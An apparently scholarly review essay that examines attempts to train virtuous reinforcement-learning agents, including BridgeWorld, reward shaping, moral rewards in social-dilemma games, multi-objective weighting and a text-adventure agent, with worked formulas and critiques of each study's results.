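Praise has a similar effect on generosity. Agents give food whenever their generosity is above 0, so raising it further doesn't make them more likely to give. But under Stenseke's rules, an agent whose generosity reaches 0.5 becomes too selfless to ask for directions, so it has to guess where the food is, even if every other agent would tell it the truth.

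The trouble is that BridgeWorld's agents don't distinguish brave rescue attempts from foolhardy ones when they give praise, as people who admire courage usually do. They could if they praised attempts only when the stream level was below 0 and blamed attempts when it was above 0. Courage would then settle near 0, because an agent that was too bold would be blamed for its foolhardy attempts and an agent that was too timid would be blamed for its refusals. But the designer would first have to work out the right threshold and build it into the rule for praise.

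### Copying the highest scorer

All the agents in a run have the same e-type, so the first condition for being an exemplar is always met, and the exemplar is whichever agent in the pair has the higher e-value. A higher e-value may partly reflect age, since it is a running total and a long-lived agent has had more time to build it up. The conditions do not include Stenseke's earlier idea of excluding agents that had merely been lucky.

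Copying exemplars spreads whatever behavior the e-type rewards. Among selfish agents, the exemplar is one that has turned away many beggars and ignored many calls for help. Adding exemplars raised the death rate among selfish agents from 3.037 to 4.076, or about five more deaths per day.

Stenseke doesn't explain why the increase was so large, but the rules suggest a reason. Selfish agents already refused to share or attempt rescues, so copying could hardly make them worse at either. But it could still change their honesty, which the selfish e-type neither rewards nor punishes. An agent that copies an exemplar copies all three virtues, including an honesty value that had nothing to do with the exemplar's success. If a high scorer happens to be a liar, lying can spread through the whole population, and agents that follow false directions soon starve. In another run, truthfulness might spread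 instead, which would also explain why this condition varied more between runs than any other. Only the data from individual runs could confirm this explanation.

Exemplars made much less difference elsewhere. Among the selfish/selfless agents, they prevented about one death every five days, and Stenseke found that they appeared to stabilise the group's virtues. Among the praise/blame agents, they led to about one extra death every three days and made the agents' virtues fluctuate more. People can also admire someone for the wrong reasons, but they can ask whether a successful person is good, while these agents can only compare their scores.

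### Two gaps in the description

The first gap is an apparent mistake in the formula for begging. An agent begs if its "begging factor" is above 0.2, where

begging factor = (1 − reserve/10) × (generosity + 1)/2

Stenseke describes the factor as hunger multiplied by selfishness, so that hungry, selfish agents beg the most. But the second part of the formula, generosity + 1, rises with generosity. Under this formula, a completely selfish agent would never beg, even when about to starve, while a completely selfless one would beg as soon as its reserve fell below 8. The publisher's PDF has the same formula. Replacing generosity + 1 with 1 − generosity would match his description, and the error may be in the paper but not in the program.

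The choice of formula matters most for the praised agents, because they become highly generous. They would constantly pass food around under the printed formula, but under the corrected one the most generous of them would starve without ever asking for food.

The second gap is more serious. Stenseke announces three e-types but describes only the selfish and praise/blame ones, and the publisher's PDF has the same omission. The third, which he calls a "selfish-selfless hybrid", produced the two lowest death rates in the study. The name suggests a reward for balancing help for others against looking after oneself, but there are many ways to define that balance. If the hybrid rewards an agent for attempting easy rescues and refusing hopeless ones, the designer supplied the golden mean and the agents only learned to follow it. If it uses only the gains and losses of the agent and the one it helps,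 the agents may have found the mean themselves, which would be a more interesting result. Stenseke offers the software and data on request, so other researchers could find out how the hybrid works.

### What a low death rate measures

Stenseke acknowledges that the death rate is a limited way to judge the agents. It describes the whole population, no agent can observe it, and such a figure may be hard to obtain outside a simulation. He calls it a crude utilitarian metric that could distract from values such as equality, freedom, respect and justice, which matter whether or not they keep anyone alive. He also notes that events in BridgeWorld happen one at a time and in a fixed order, unlike events in the real world.

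In his dissertation, *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) still says BridgeWorld demonstrates the promise of artificial virtue ethics. But he also concludes that it is impossible to compare or benchmark the moral performance of machines, and he recommends starting from the human practice in which a machine will work instead of from a moral theory. If he is right about benchmarks, the death rates show which rewards kept the most agents alive, but they don't rank the agents by virtue.

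The experiments also left out freeloaders, the threat that makes cooperation difficult. Stenseke says that selfish freeloaders would exploit selfless agents in a mixed population, but he never mixed e-types in a run. A mutant in a praise/blame population may be born selfish, but it responds to praise and blame like everyone else and soon learns to share. A freeloader that didn't care about praise would be a harder test. Stenseke does propose studying the agents in simpler games, where one could ask which virtues would survive evolution. One such game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

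He also did not include agents that followed a fixed rule, such as "attempt a rescue if the odds are better than even, and always tell the truth". A population of such agents would have had the minimum of 0.75 drownings per fall from the first day, without any learning. Learning from praise would not have provided the usual advantage over a fixed rule, which is the ability to adapt when the world changes. If the river became so dangerous that hardly any rescue succeeded, the others would still praise every attempt and blame every refusal, and the survivors would go on learning to jump in.

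## Can virtue be taught by rewarding virtuous behaviour?

In BridgeWorld, praise rewarded acts that Stenseke had labelled brave, generous or honest. Other researchers have rewarded virtue more directly, by adding a moral bonus to an agent's ordinary reward or replacing that reward with a moral one. A theorem from 1999 shows when such a bonus can change what an agent ends up doing, and this poses a dilemma for builders of virtuous agents.

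### Bonuses that cancel out

Reward shaping means giving a learning agent extra rewards to guide it. If the original reward is R, the agent trains on R + F, where F is the shaping reward. This is useful when the original reward comes only at the end of a long task, because an agent that acts at random may take a very long time to reach it.

Shaping can backfire. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, because it earned a reward on part of every lap.

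Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. The shaping reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is then

F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole sequence of states, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

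[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀)

Every term cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. The return of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing more about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, may make a different policy optimal.

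The bonuses cancel completely for the clerk agent. Suppose its designer wants it to value a clean record. She records in the state whether the agent has ever accepted a bribe, and gives "employed with a clean record" a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. The agent now loses 10 points when it accepts its first bribe, since 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. But it also loses 1 point each day it stays clean, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the discounted total of these daily losses is also 10. If the office catches one bribe in ten, always refusing returns 10 without the shaping and always accepting returns about 15.8. With the shaping they return 0 and about 5.8, so taking bribes is still better by the same margin.

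The earlier flat penalty of 1.5 per bribe is not a difference of potentials, and at this detection rate it does make refusing the better policy.

A virtue bonus that comes from a potential function can only help the agent learn behaviour that was already optimal without it. Any other bonus can give the agent a new objective, but the designer then has to decide how much money honesty is worth. Neither approach is much like moral education as Aristotle understood it. A child may begin by sharing for praise and end up caring about the other children, but the clerk agent keeps maximising the total reward the designer specified.

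The first option can still have an effect. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting a Q-learning agent with different estimates in its table. Starting estimates affect what an agent tries first, so they can matter if training ends early.

Shaping rewards can also matter when several agents learn together. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, but found that it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. If two agents could settle into either trust or mutual suspicion, a good potential function might lead them to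 trust, but it couldn't make them trustworthy where cheating is always the better policy.

### Learning from what people normally do

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017), an early attempt to shape an agent's ethics, belongs firmly to the second kind. Wu and Lin wanted to spare designers from writing a reward for every moral situation. The designer of a shopping robot, for example, shouldn't have to think of lost children and wet floors. They assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so records of ordinary behaviour can supply the ethics that the designer's reward leaves out.

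Their program estimates from these records how likely a person is to take each action in each state. It then compares the estimate with the agent's own probabilities:

- If people almost never take an action and the agent is more likely to take it, the agent gets a penalty.
- If people usually take an action and the agent is less likely to, the agent gets a bonus.
- Otherwise the reward stays as it was.

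The size of the penalty or bonus depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

In the first experiment, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid to fetch milk. It gets 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 point for each move that doesn't reach it. The grid also contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforts the baby, and entering a quiet baby's square hurts it, but neither affects the original reward. There are 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, and without shaping the robot has no reason to prefer one that avoids hurting babies. With shaping, it stepped on fewer quiet babies, comforted more crying ones, and learned to reach the milk about as quickly.

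The other two experiments involve driving. In one, the shaped agent hit far fewer injured cats, with no significant change in its collisions with cars. In the other, it rescued many more confused elderly people from the traffic but earned slightly less reward. For simplicity, Wu and Lin count driving through an elderly person's position as picking that person up. The agent therefore learns from the records whether the same manoeuvre is cruel, as with the cats, or kind, as with the elderly people.

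But Wu and Lin generated these records with simulated walkers and drivers, not real people. The simulations followed ethical rules, such as avoiding quiet babies with a probability of 0.95. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn rules from a simulated population, but they don't test the assumption that ordinary human conduct is a good moral example. That assumption would fail in an office where every clerk takes bribes, because refusing would be rare and ethics shaping would penalise it.

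The milk robot also fails even the modest version of Aristotle's knowledge condition. Its state is only its coordinates, so it learns which squares to enter and which to avoid. If someone moved the babies after training, it would still avoid the squares where they had been.

### Three games and six rewards

Wu and Lin added ethics to the original task. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead replaced their agents' ordinary reward, the payoff from the game, with a moral one. They call this reward intrinsic, meaning that the agent computes it by its own moral rule.

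Two agents repeatedly play a game in which both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs for each round are below, with the cooperator's payoff first where only one agent cooperates.

| Moves | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

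In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player is motivated to defect by greed, because defecting against a cooperator scores 4 instead of 3, and by fear, because cooperating with a defector scores only 1. The Volunteer's Dilemma involves only greed, since both players get the worst payoff if nobody volunteers, but each would prefer the other to volunteer. In the Stag Hunt, the only motive is fear. Two hunters do best by catching a stag together, but a hunter who doesn't trust the other to cooperate will hunt a hare alone.

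The agents use Q-learning. Each one remembers only the last pair of moves, so its table has four states and two actions, or eight entries. After each round it updates one entry:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α[R + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

R is the reward the agent has just received, and max Q(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate of the value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α is 0.01, so each update moves an entry 1 per cent of the way towards the new evidence. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The agents at first play entirely at random, and the share of random moves falls steadily to zero over 10,000 rounds. Tennant and colleagues ran every pairing 100 times and recorded the moves in the final round.

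The six types of agent differ only in R. The last column gives the researchers' own classification.

| Agent | Reward in each round | Source of morality |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | its own payoff | none |
| Utilitarian | the sum of both payoffs | external or internal, based on consequences |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the other agent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | external norm |
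| Virtue-equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs ÷ their sum) | internal, based on consequences |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | internal norm |
| Virtue-mixed | a weighted average of the equality reward and a kindness reward rescaled to 1 | internal, both kinds |

Tennant and colleagues regard a virtue as internal because it is one of the agent's own values, while a duty comes from society. This distinction is reasonable for people, but in the program the deontological and kindness rewards are both short formulas that the researchers wrote, and the learning algorithm handles them in the same way.

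### Who cooperated with whom?

Four types always cooperated with one another, in all three games: the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents. The selfish agent always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and therefore exploited these four in every run. It did better by its partners in the other games, as the rates of mutual cooperation show:

| Pair | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
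|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the four cooperative types | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Selfish with a cooperative type | 0% | over 40% | over 55% |
| Selfish with virtue-equality | 0% | 34% | 45% |

The middle column probably shows that the selfish agent hadn't finished learning, not that a selfish agent can learn to volunteer. A selfish agent that faces a reliable cooperator in the Volunteer's Dilemma should always defect, because defecting gives it a reward of 5 instead of 4. In the appendix, where Tennant and colleagues matched the agents with opponents that never learn, the selfish agent did learn to exploit one that always cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, it correctly learned to cooperate with the same opponent.

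The payoffs suggest why learning partners made such a difference. Early in training, all agents play at random, and against a random partner both moves have an average payoff of 3 in the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. The selfish agent therefore has no reason to prefer either move while it is exploring most. By the time its partner becomes predictable, the selfish agent may have settled on either one.

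The deontological agent's reward rule punishes only defection against an agent that has just cooperated, so it has no reason to prefer either move against a constant defector. It defected in half the runs against a fixed opponent that always defects. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma it never defected against the selfish learner, which had also learned to defect every time, and the reward rule alone doesn't explain the difference.

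### Equality without welfare

The virtue-equality agent behaved worst of the five moral types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it exploited the four cooperative types in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. When two virtue-equality agents met, both defected in 50 per cent of runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 40 per cent in the Volunteer's Dilemma and 48 per cent in the Stag Hunt.

The reason for the mutual defection is clear from what each agent would earn in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

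| The agent's move | Its partner's move | Payoffs | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1, 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defect | Defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If both agents cooperate, the difference between their payoffs is 0 and the equality reward is 1 − 0/6 = 1. If both defect, the reward is 1 − 0/4 = 1. An equality agent therefore earns the maximum reward when its payoff matches its partner's, whether both payoffs are high or low. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, two such agents can earn the maximum reward in every round while both receive the lowest payoff in the game.

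If equality is all that matters, making the better-off person worse off is an improvement even when it helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism. A fair person would usually want both parties to do well and would object to one taking advantage of the other, but the equality reward depends only on how the two compare.

Exploitation has a different cause, because a virtue-equality agent that defects against a cooperator earns only 0.4 instead of the 1 it could have earned. Tennant and colleagues traced this behaviour to slow learning. When they extended the games to 50,000 rounds, the equality agent learned a fully cooperative policy in every run. The reward favours that policy against steady cooperators, but between two equality agents it still provides no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

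Matching the other player protects the equality agent. It defected against the selfish agent in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the selfish agent couldn't exploit it. But a purely selfish agent did the same thing in the same game, so this behaviour is weak evidence of a concern for fairness.

### Kindness as a duty

The kindness reward gives the agent 5 points for cooperating, regardless of payoffs. The agent gets them even if its partner defects, and would get them even if cooperation did the partner no good. The best policy is therefore to cooperate in every state, whatever the agent's table records about its partner.

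The rule "always cooperate" is much closer to a duty than to a virtue in Aristotle's sense. It is even stricter than the deontological agent's rule, which permits defecting against a partner that has just defected. The researchers classify kindness as norm-based and equality as consequence-based, and point out that virtues can have either foundation. But once the two virtue agents are classified this way, nothing else in their learning process is specific to virtue ethics.

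The kindness agent comes closer to virtue than the others in one respect, because it is rewarded for the cooperative act itself, so cooperation isn't a means to money or approval. A defender could say this meets a modest version of the condition that a virtuous person chooses the act for its own sake. The agent does less well on knowledge. If "cooperate" became the name of a move that hurt the other player, the agent would learn to make that move just as readily, whereas a kind person pays attention to whether someone is being helped.

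The table also shows why these experiments provide little evidence about which moral theory works best. Utilitarian, kindness and evenly mixed agents all earn more by cooperating, whatever the partner does, so they end up behaving identically. A small change in the payoffs would make their behaviour differ. If an agent that cooperated with a defector got −1 instead of 1, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the payoffs would sum to 3, compared with 4 for mutual defection. A utilitarian agent would then learn to defect against a constant defector, while the kindness agent would continue to cooperate.

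### Mixing two virtues

Tennant and colleagues introduced the mixed agent because people have more than one virtue. Its reward is

β × equality + (1 − β) × kindness

where β is the weight on equality. With β at 0.5, the agent behaved just like the kindness agent and was equally easy to exploit. Only weights above 0.8 made it defend itself, and it then behaved essentially like a pure equality agent. No weight produced an agent that was kind to cooperators and firm with exploiters, although that is roughly what one would hope for from combining the two virtues.

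The change in the Prisoner's Dilemma should come at a lower β than it does. Against a constant defector, cooperating earns 0.4β + (1 − β) and defecting earns β, so defecting is better once β exceeds 0.625. Slow learning may again explain the delay. Against the random partners of early training, cooperating earns more on average at any β below 1, and the agent later has to unlearn its preference for it.

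The formula combines the rewards for two virtues into one number before the agent learns anything, so a gain in kindness can offset a loss of equality. Other designers keep the rewards separate for this reason.

### What counted as a good outcome

To judge the results, Tennant and colleagues added up three quantities over each game: the agents' combined payoff, the equality of their payoffs, and the lower of the two payoffs in each round. Any pairing of the four cooperative types did best on all three.

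The first two measures are the utilitarian and equality rewards under other names. But the utilitarian agent produced no more total payoff than the deontological, kindness and mixed agents, and the equality agent produced less equality than those four because in some runs it hadn't finished learning. An agent trained on a goal can therefore do worse at it than an agent trained on something simpler. Kindness had no measure of its own, so it was judged by its good results, as a utilitarian would be.

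Tennant and colleagues report that agents achieved a lower total in the Stag Hunt than in the other games, which is hard to reconcile with the payoffs. Two cooperators together earn 10 points a round in the Stag Hunt, compared with 8 in the Volunteer's Dilemma and 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the four cooperative types cooperated with one another every time.

### Mixed company

These experiments are more informative about how agents affect one another than about virtue. The same kindness agent either formed an ideal pair or was completely exploited, depending on its partner. A designer who tested it only with copies of itself would see complete cooperation and miss that it could be exploited. BridgeWorld had the same limitation. Testing all the pairings showed that an agent that cooperates unconditionally needs some protection against exploiters.

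One possible protection is the freedom to choose one's partners. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) moves from pairs to whole populations. Agents with different moral rewards play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a selection mechanism determines who plays with whom. The researchers varied how common each type of agent was and found that certain types of moral agent steered selfish ones towards more cooperative behaviour. They have since used similar rewards to train language models.

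The change in the selfish agents is important because they never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the earlier study. A designer might therefore improve a population's conduct without rewriting every agent's reward, which is useful if other people built some of the agents. But the selfish agents still learn only from their own payoffs. If they cooperate because it brings them better partners, they resemble the clerk who refuses bribes while the auditors are strict, and they would have no reason to keep cooperating once partners were easy to find.

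## Does giving each trait its own objective keep virtues from being traded away?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each virtue, whereas Tennant and colleagues' mixed agent added the rewards together. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert were drawn to it because they think human values are inherently multi-objective, whether described as duties, utility or virtues. Separate rewards make the trade-offs between virtues visible, but someone still has to choose one, and designers usually do so by adding the rewards together again with weights.

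### Keeping the scores apart

With several objectives, the reward for each step is a vector with one number for each objective. For example, the clerk agent could receive its pay as one number and −1 for each bribe it accepts as another. If the office catches one bribe in ten, an agent that always refuses bribes gets a return of (10, 0), and one that always accepts them gets about (15.8, −5.3).

Neither policy is better on both objectives. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A clerk that took bribes and lost the money each time would return about (5.3, −5.3), and always refusing dominates that policy. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and here it includes both always refusing and always accepting.

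The front doesn't tell the designer which of its policies to use. As Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain, vectors have no complete ranking until someone adds a utility function, a rule that turns each vector into one number. This step is called scalarisation. There are several ways to choose:

- *Weights.* The designer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With a weight of 1 on pay, the clerk agent refuses bribes if the weight on honesty is above 1.1. A larger bribe would require a larger weight.
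- *Thresholds.* The designer sets a minimum for one objective and maximises another among the policies that meet it.
- *Strict priority.* The designer ranks the objectives, and a lower one only breaks ties. If honesty comes first, no bribe is large enough.

### How much weight does civility need?

A large enough weight can work like strict priority. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) showed how to calculate the weight needed. Their example is the Public Civility Game, in which garbage blocks an agent's way to work. The agent can throw the garbage aside, which hurts another agent if one is standing there, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The agent earns 20 points for reaching work and loses 1 for every step before that.

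The method has five steps:

1. *Describe the value.* Civility consists of a norm against hitting anyone with garbage and a score from −1 to 1 for how praiseworthy an act is. Using the bin scores 1 and hitting someone scores −1.
2. *Turn it into a reward.* The agent loses 1 point for each norm it breaks and gains the praise score of any praiseworthy act. A blameworthy act that breaks no norm earns 0.
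3. *Define the target.* An ethical policy never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as possible. An ethical-optimal policy earns the most individual reward of all the ethical policies. In the game, it uses the bin and otherwise gets to work as fast as it can.
4. *Find the weight.* The algorithm computes the convex hull, which contains every policy that is best for at least one choice of positive weights. It takes the policy with the highest ethical score and the runner-up, and finds the weight at which they tie.
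5. *Train the agent.* The agent uses ordinary Q-learning, and its reward is its individual reward plus the ethical reward multiplied by a weight just above the tie.

In the Public Civility Game, the convex hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Best if the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
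| Regimented: obeys the norm | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last threshold comes from comparing the ethical policy with the regimented one:

*w* > (1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 7

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight at 7.1, and the agent settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. (They print the weight as 0.71 at one point, but that would make the unethical policy the best one.)

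They also prove that a sufficient weight always exists if the environment is finite and at least one ethical policy is possible. A less ethical policy may earn more individual reward, but that advantage is fixed, while its ethical shortfall counts for more as the weight rises and eventually outweighs the advantage.

The required weight depends on the size of the competing reward as well as on the value. With the game's discount factor of 0.7, the returns in the table match a trip of three steps for the unethical policy and five for the ethical one. If reaching work earned 40 points instead of 20 and the weight stayed at 7.1, the unethical policy would score about 8.0 and the ethical policy about 5.7. The agent would then learn to throw garbage at people unless the designer reran the algorithm. With strict priority, the designer would not need to make this adjustment.

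### Is civility a virtue here?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues offer a method of value alignment, or getting an agent to act in line with human values. They wanted a definition of moral value that would suit any of the main ethical theories, and they don't present their method as virtue ethics. In a footnote, they distinguish a value such as honesty from the virtue of honesty, a character trait of someone who truly realises the value.

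Their distinction between penalties and praise is still useful for thinking about virtue. With a weight of 6, the agent does its duty and no more, while with a weight of 7.1 it goes out of its way to clean up. Many moral philosophers think some good acts go beyond duty, and an agent trained only on penalties would have no reason to perform them.

An ethical policy has to be as praiseworthy as possible, which leaves little room for a golden mean. If the designer gave larger gifts a higher praise score, the agent would learn to give away all it could. The designer could score extravagant gifts as blameworthy, but such gifts would then earn 0, the same as giving nothing, unless a norm also prohibited them.

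Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, call the method "a purely utilitarian approach" because it relies on a second reward function for its ethical goals. That label is too broad. The agent is penalised for the act of breaking a norm, not for the other agent's injuries, which is closer to deontology. Their own agents also earn rewards for reaching trait goals, such as a certain level of gentleness. They are right, though, that the agent in the Public Civility Game uses the bin because doing so maximises a number.

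The method also does little to resolve conflicts between virtues, because it handles one moral value at a time. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave out moral dilemmas and suggest ranking several values in future work. Even within one value, the method adds penalties and praise together, so an agent might break one norm in order to perform two praiseworthy acts. The guarantee avoids this problem through the assumption that some policy can break no norms and still collect the maximum praise.

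### Three ways to write a rejection letter

Two virtues can conflict in a way that no choice of weights will resolve. Suppose the licensing office uses a program to write to people whose applications have failed, and the designer scores each policy for honesty and kindness:

- *Blunt* (10, 0): The letter lists every fault in the kitchen and makes no effort to spare the applicant's feelings.
- *Soothing* (0, 10): The letter blames a shortage of permits and wishes the applicant luck.
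- *Balanced* (4, 4): The letter gently explains the main fault and leaves out the rest.

All three are on the Pareto front, since none is at least as good as another on both virtues. But if honesty has a weight of *w* and kindness has a weight of 1 − *w*, their totals are

10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4

The first two totals add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more. The balanced policy never has the highest total, whatever the weights. A designer who adjusted the weights would see the program switch from soothing letters to blunt ones at *w* = 0.5, with nothing in between.

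No weight selects the balanced policy because it lies below the straight line between the two extremes, and so is not on the convex hull. If it scored (6, 6), it would have the highest weighted score at any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6. Weighting can therefore select some compromises, but not those that give up too much of one virtue for what they gain in the other.

Other rules do select the balanced policy:

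| Rule | Blunt | Soothing | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of ½ | 5 | 5 | **4** |
| The lower of the two scores | 0 | 0 | **4** |
| The product of the two scores | 0 | 0 | **16** |

Under the second and third rules, a large amount of one virtue can't make up for a complete lack of another. Vamplew and colleagues describe a version of the product rule that researchers use to balance different people's interests, and here it balances virtues.

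A threshold also works if the designer chooses the right one. With a minimum honesty score of 4, the balanced letter is the kindest acceptable one, but with a minimum of 5, only the blunt letter qualifies. Strict priority rules out the balanced letter, because the program writes blunt letters if honesty comes first and soothing ones if kindness does.

### Balance on average

The program can also do better on average than the balanced policy by tossing a coin before each letter and writing a blunt one for heads and a soothing one for tails. Its average score is then (5, 5), which beats the balanced policy's (4, 4) on both virtues. So the balanced policy is no longer on the Pareto front if the designer allows randomising and judges policies by their averages.

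But no applicant receives a letter that scores (5, 5). Half receive a truthful but unkind letter and the rest receive a kind but untruthful one, so the agent switches between two failings instead of balancing the two virtues.

If only the lower score counts, the coin toss beats the balanced policy only when the designer averages the letters before applying that rule. The coin toss then gets 5. If the designer applies the rule to each letter first, it gets 0, because every letter has a 0 for one virtue. The balanced policy gets 4 either way. With weights, the order makes no difference, so a weighted sum can't express a preference for balance in every letter.

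In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested how much this matters in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights monsters. In one of three scenarios, the agent was not supposed to kill harmless creatures such as cows and snails, although they were easy food. An agent trained only on the game's reward killed at least one of them in 95 per cent of episodes.

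The researchers compared ways of combining the game's reward with a penalty for killing, including these three:

- *A fixed weight on the penalty.* The agent killed more than one creature in 13.8 per cent of episodes. In the worst tenth of episodes, it killed 2.20 on average.
- *A limit on the average number of killings.* During training, the program adjusted the weight on the penalty to keep the average within the limit. The agent killed more than one creature in 1.3 per cent of episodes, and the average in its worst tenth was 1.14.
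- *A threshold for each episode.* The game's reward counted for almost nothing once the agent had killed more than one creature in an episode. It did so in only 0.4 per cent of episodes, and the average in its worst tenth was 1.04.

The last two agents earned nearly the same game score, 34.3 and 34.2, so the stricter guarantee barely lowered the score. The agent with the fixed weight earned slightly more, 35.3, but killed more often. On a plot of average game score against average killings, all the methods lay along the same curve, so the averages alone did not show the difference in the worst episodes.

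Singh and colleagues trained each type of agent only three times, in a single game. In a second scenario, which limited how much wood the agent could cut, the threshold again did much better than a limit on the average, but one of the training runs collapsed. Both scenarios also pit one moral objective against the game's reward, so they don't show how an agent would balance two virtues.

The threshold also resembles an allowance more than a virtue, because a kind person who had killed no cows today would not think that entitled her to kill one. The agent that could kill one creature without losing its game reward did so in about half of all episodes. A stricter version with no allowance killed almost nothing and earned 30.9 points, compared with 37.1 for the agent without any moral training.

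### Five moral scores in a text adventure

Ghasemi and Crowley had already suggested giving each virtue its own reward as a research direction. Sagar's agent in *Patronus* comes fairly close to this, with five separate moral scores based on moral foundations theory. This psychological theory divides morality into five pairs of virtues and vices: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation.

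The agent plays text adventures, in which it reads a description of a scene and types a command. A language model labelled the morally significant events in five games with the virtues and vices they involved. When the agent considers a command, the program starts with *Q*, its estimate of how much game reward the command will lead to, and adjusts it:

*Q*′ = *Q* − 10 × (sum over the five foundations of weight × (vice − virtue))

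Each vice and virtue is scored 0 or 1, and the weights add up to about 1. With equal weights of 0.2, a command that involves both harm and cheating loses 4 points. The formula adds up the separate scores before the agent acts. If the agent hurts a stranger to protect a companion, and the action is labeled as both harm and loyalty, the two cancel out and the penalty is 0.

Sagar also took weights from a study of Americans' political and moral views. The liberal profile gives care a weight of 0.262 and loyalty 0.173, while the conservative profile gives them 0.195 and 0.202. With these weights, the liberal agent would lose about 0.9 points for hurting the stranger, and the conservative agent would gain 0.07. Anyone can read these priorities from the list of weights, which is an advantage over a single score for morality. But the weights stay the same whoever the stranger is and whatever the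 companion has done.

Sagar compared these agents with one that had no moral training and one that used a single score from a moral classifier:

| Agent | Share of game completed | Virtue per 1% completed | Vice per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral training | 6.55% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Single moral score | 5.00% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Five scores, equal weights | 6.29% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Liberal | 6.43% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
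| Moderate | 6.35% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Conservative | 5.82% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The gains in virtue come mostly from a labelling error. The game *Enchanter* stops players who try to enter dangerous areas and warns them about hazards such as quicksand. The language model labelled these warnings as care, so the agents got credit for care when they tried to walk into danger. The moderate agent gained the most from this, which explains its high score. Without *Enchanter*, virtue falls to almost zero for all the agents.

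The reduction in vice is more reliable. Excluding *Enchanter*, the agent with equal weights committed 0.02 vices per 1 per cent completed, compared with 0.06 for the agent without moral training. But the agents were steered and graded using the same labels, so labelling mistakes wouldn't show up as bad behaviour. When Sagar checked 150 of the labels, he fully agreed with 71 per cent and found 19 per cent completely wrong.

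The comparison also doesn't show that five scores are better than one, because the single-score agent relied on a classifier to judge its commands, while the others had labels made for the events in these particular games. A fairer comparison would have included a single-score agent that used one overall label for each event. Sagar describes such a method but leaves it out.

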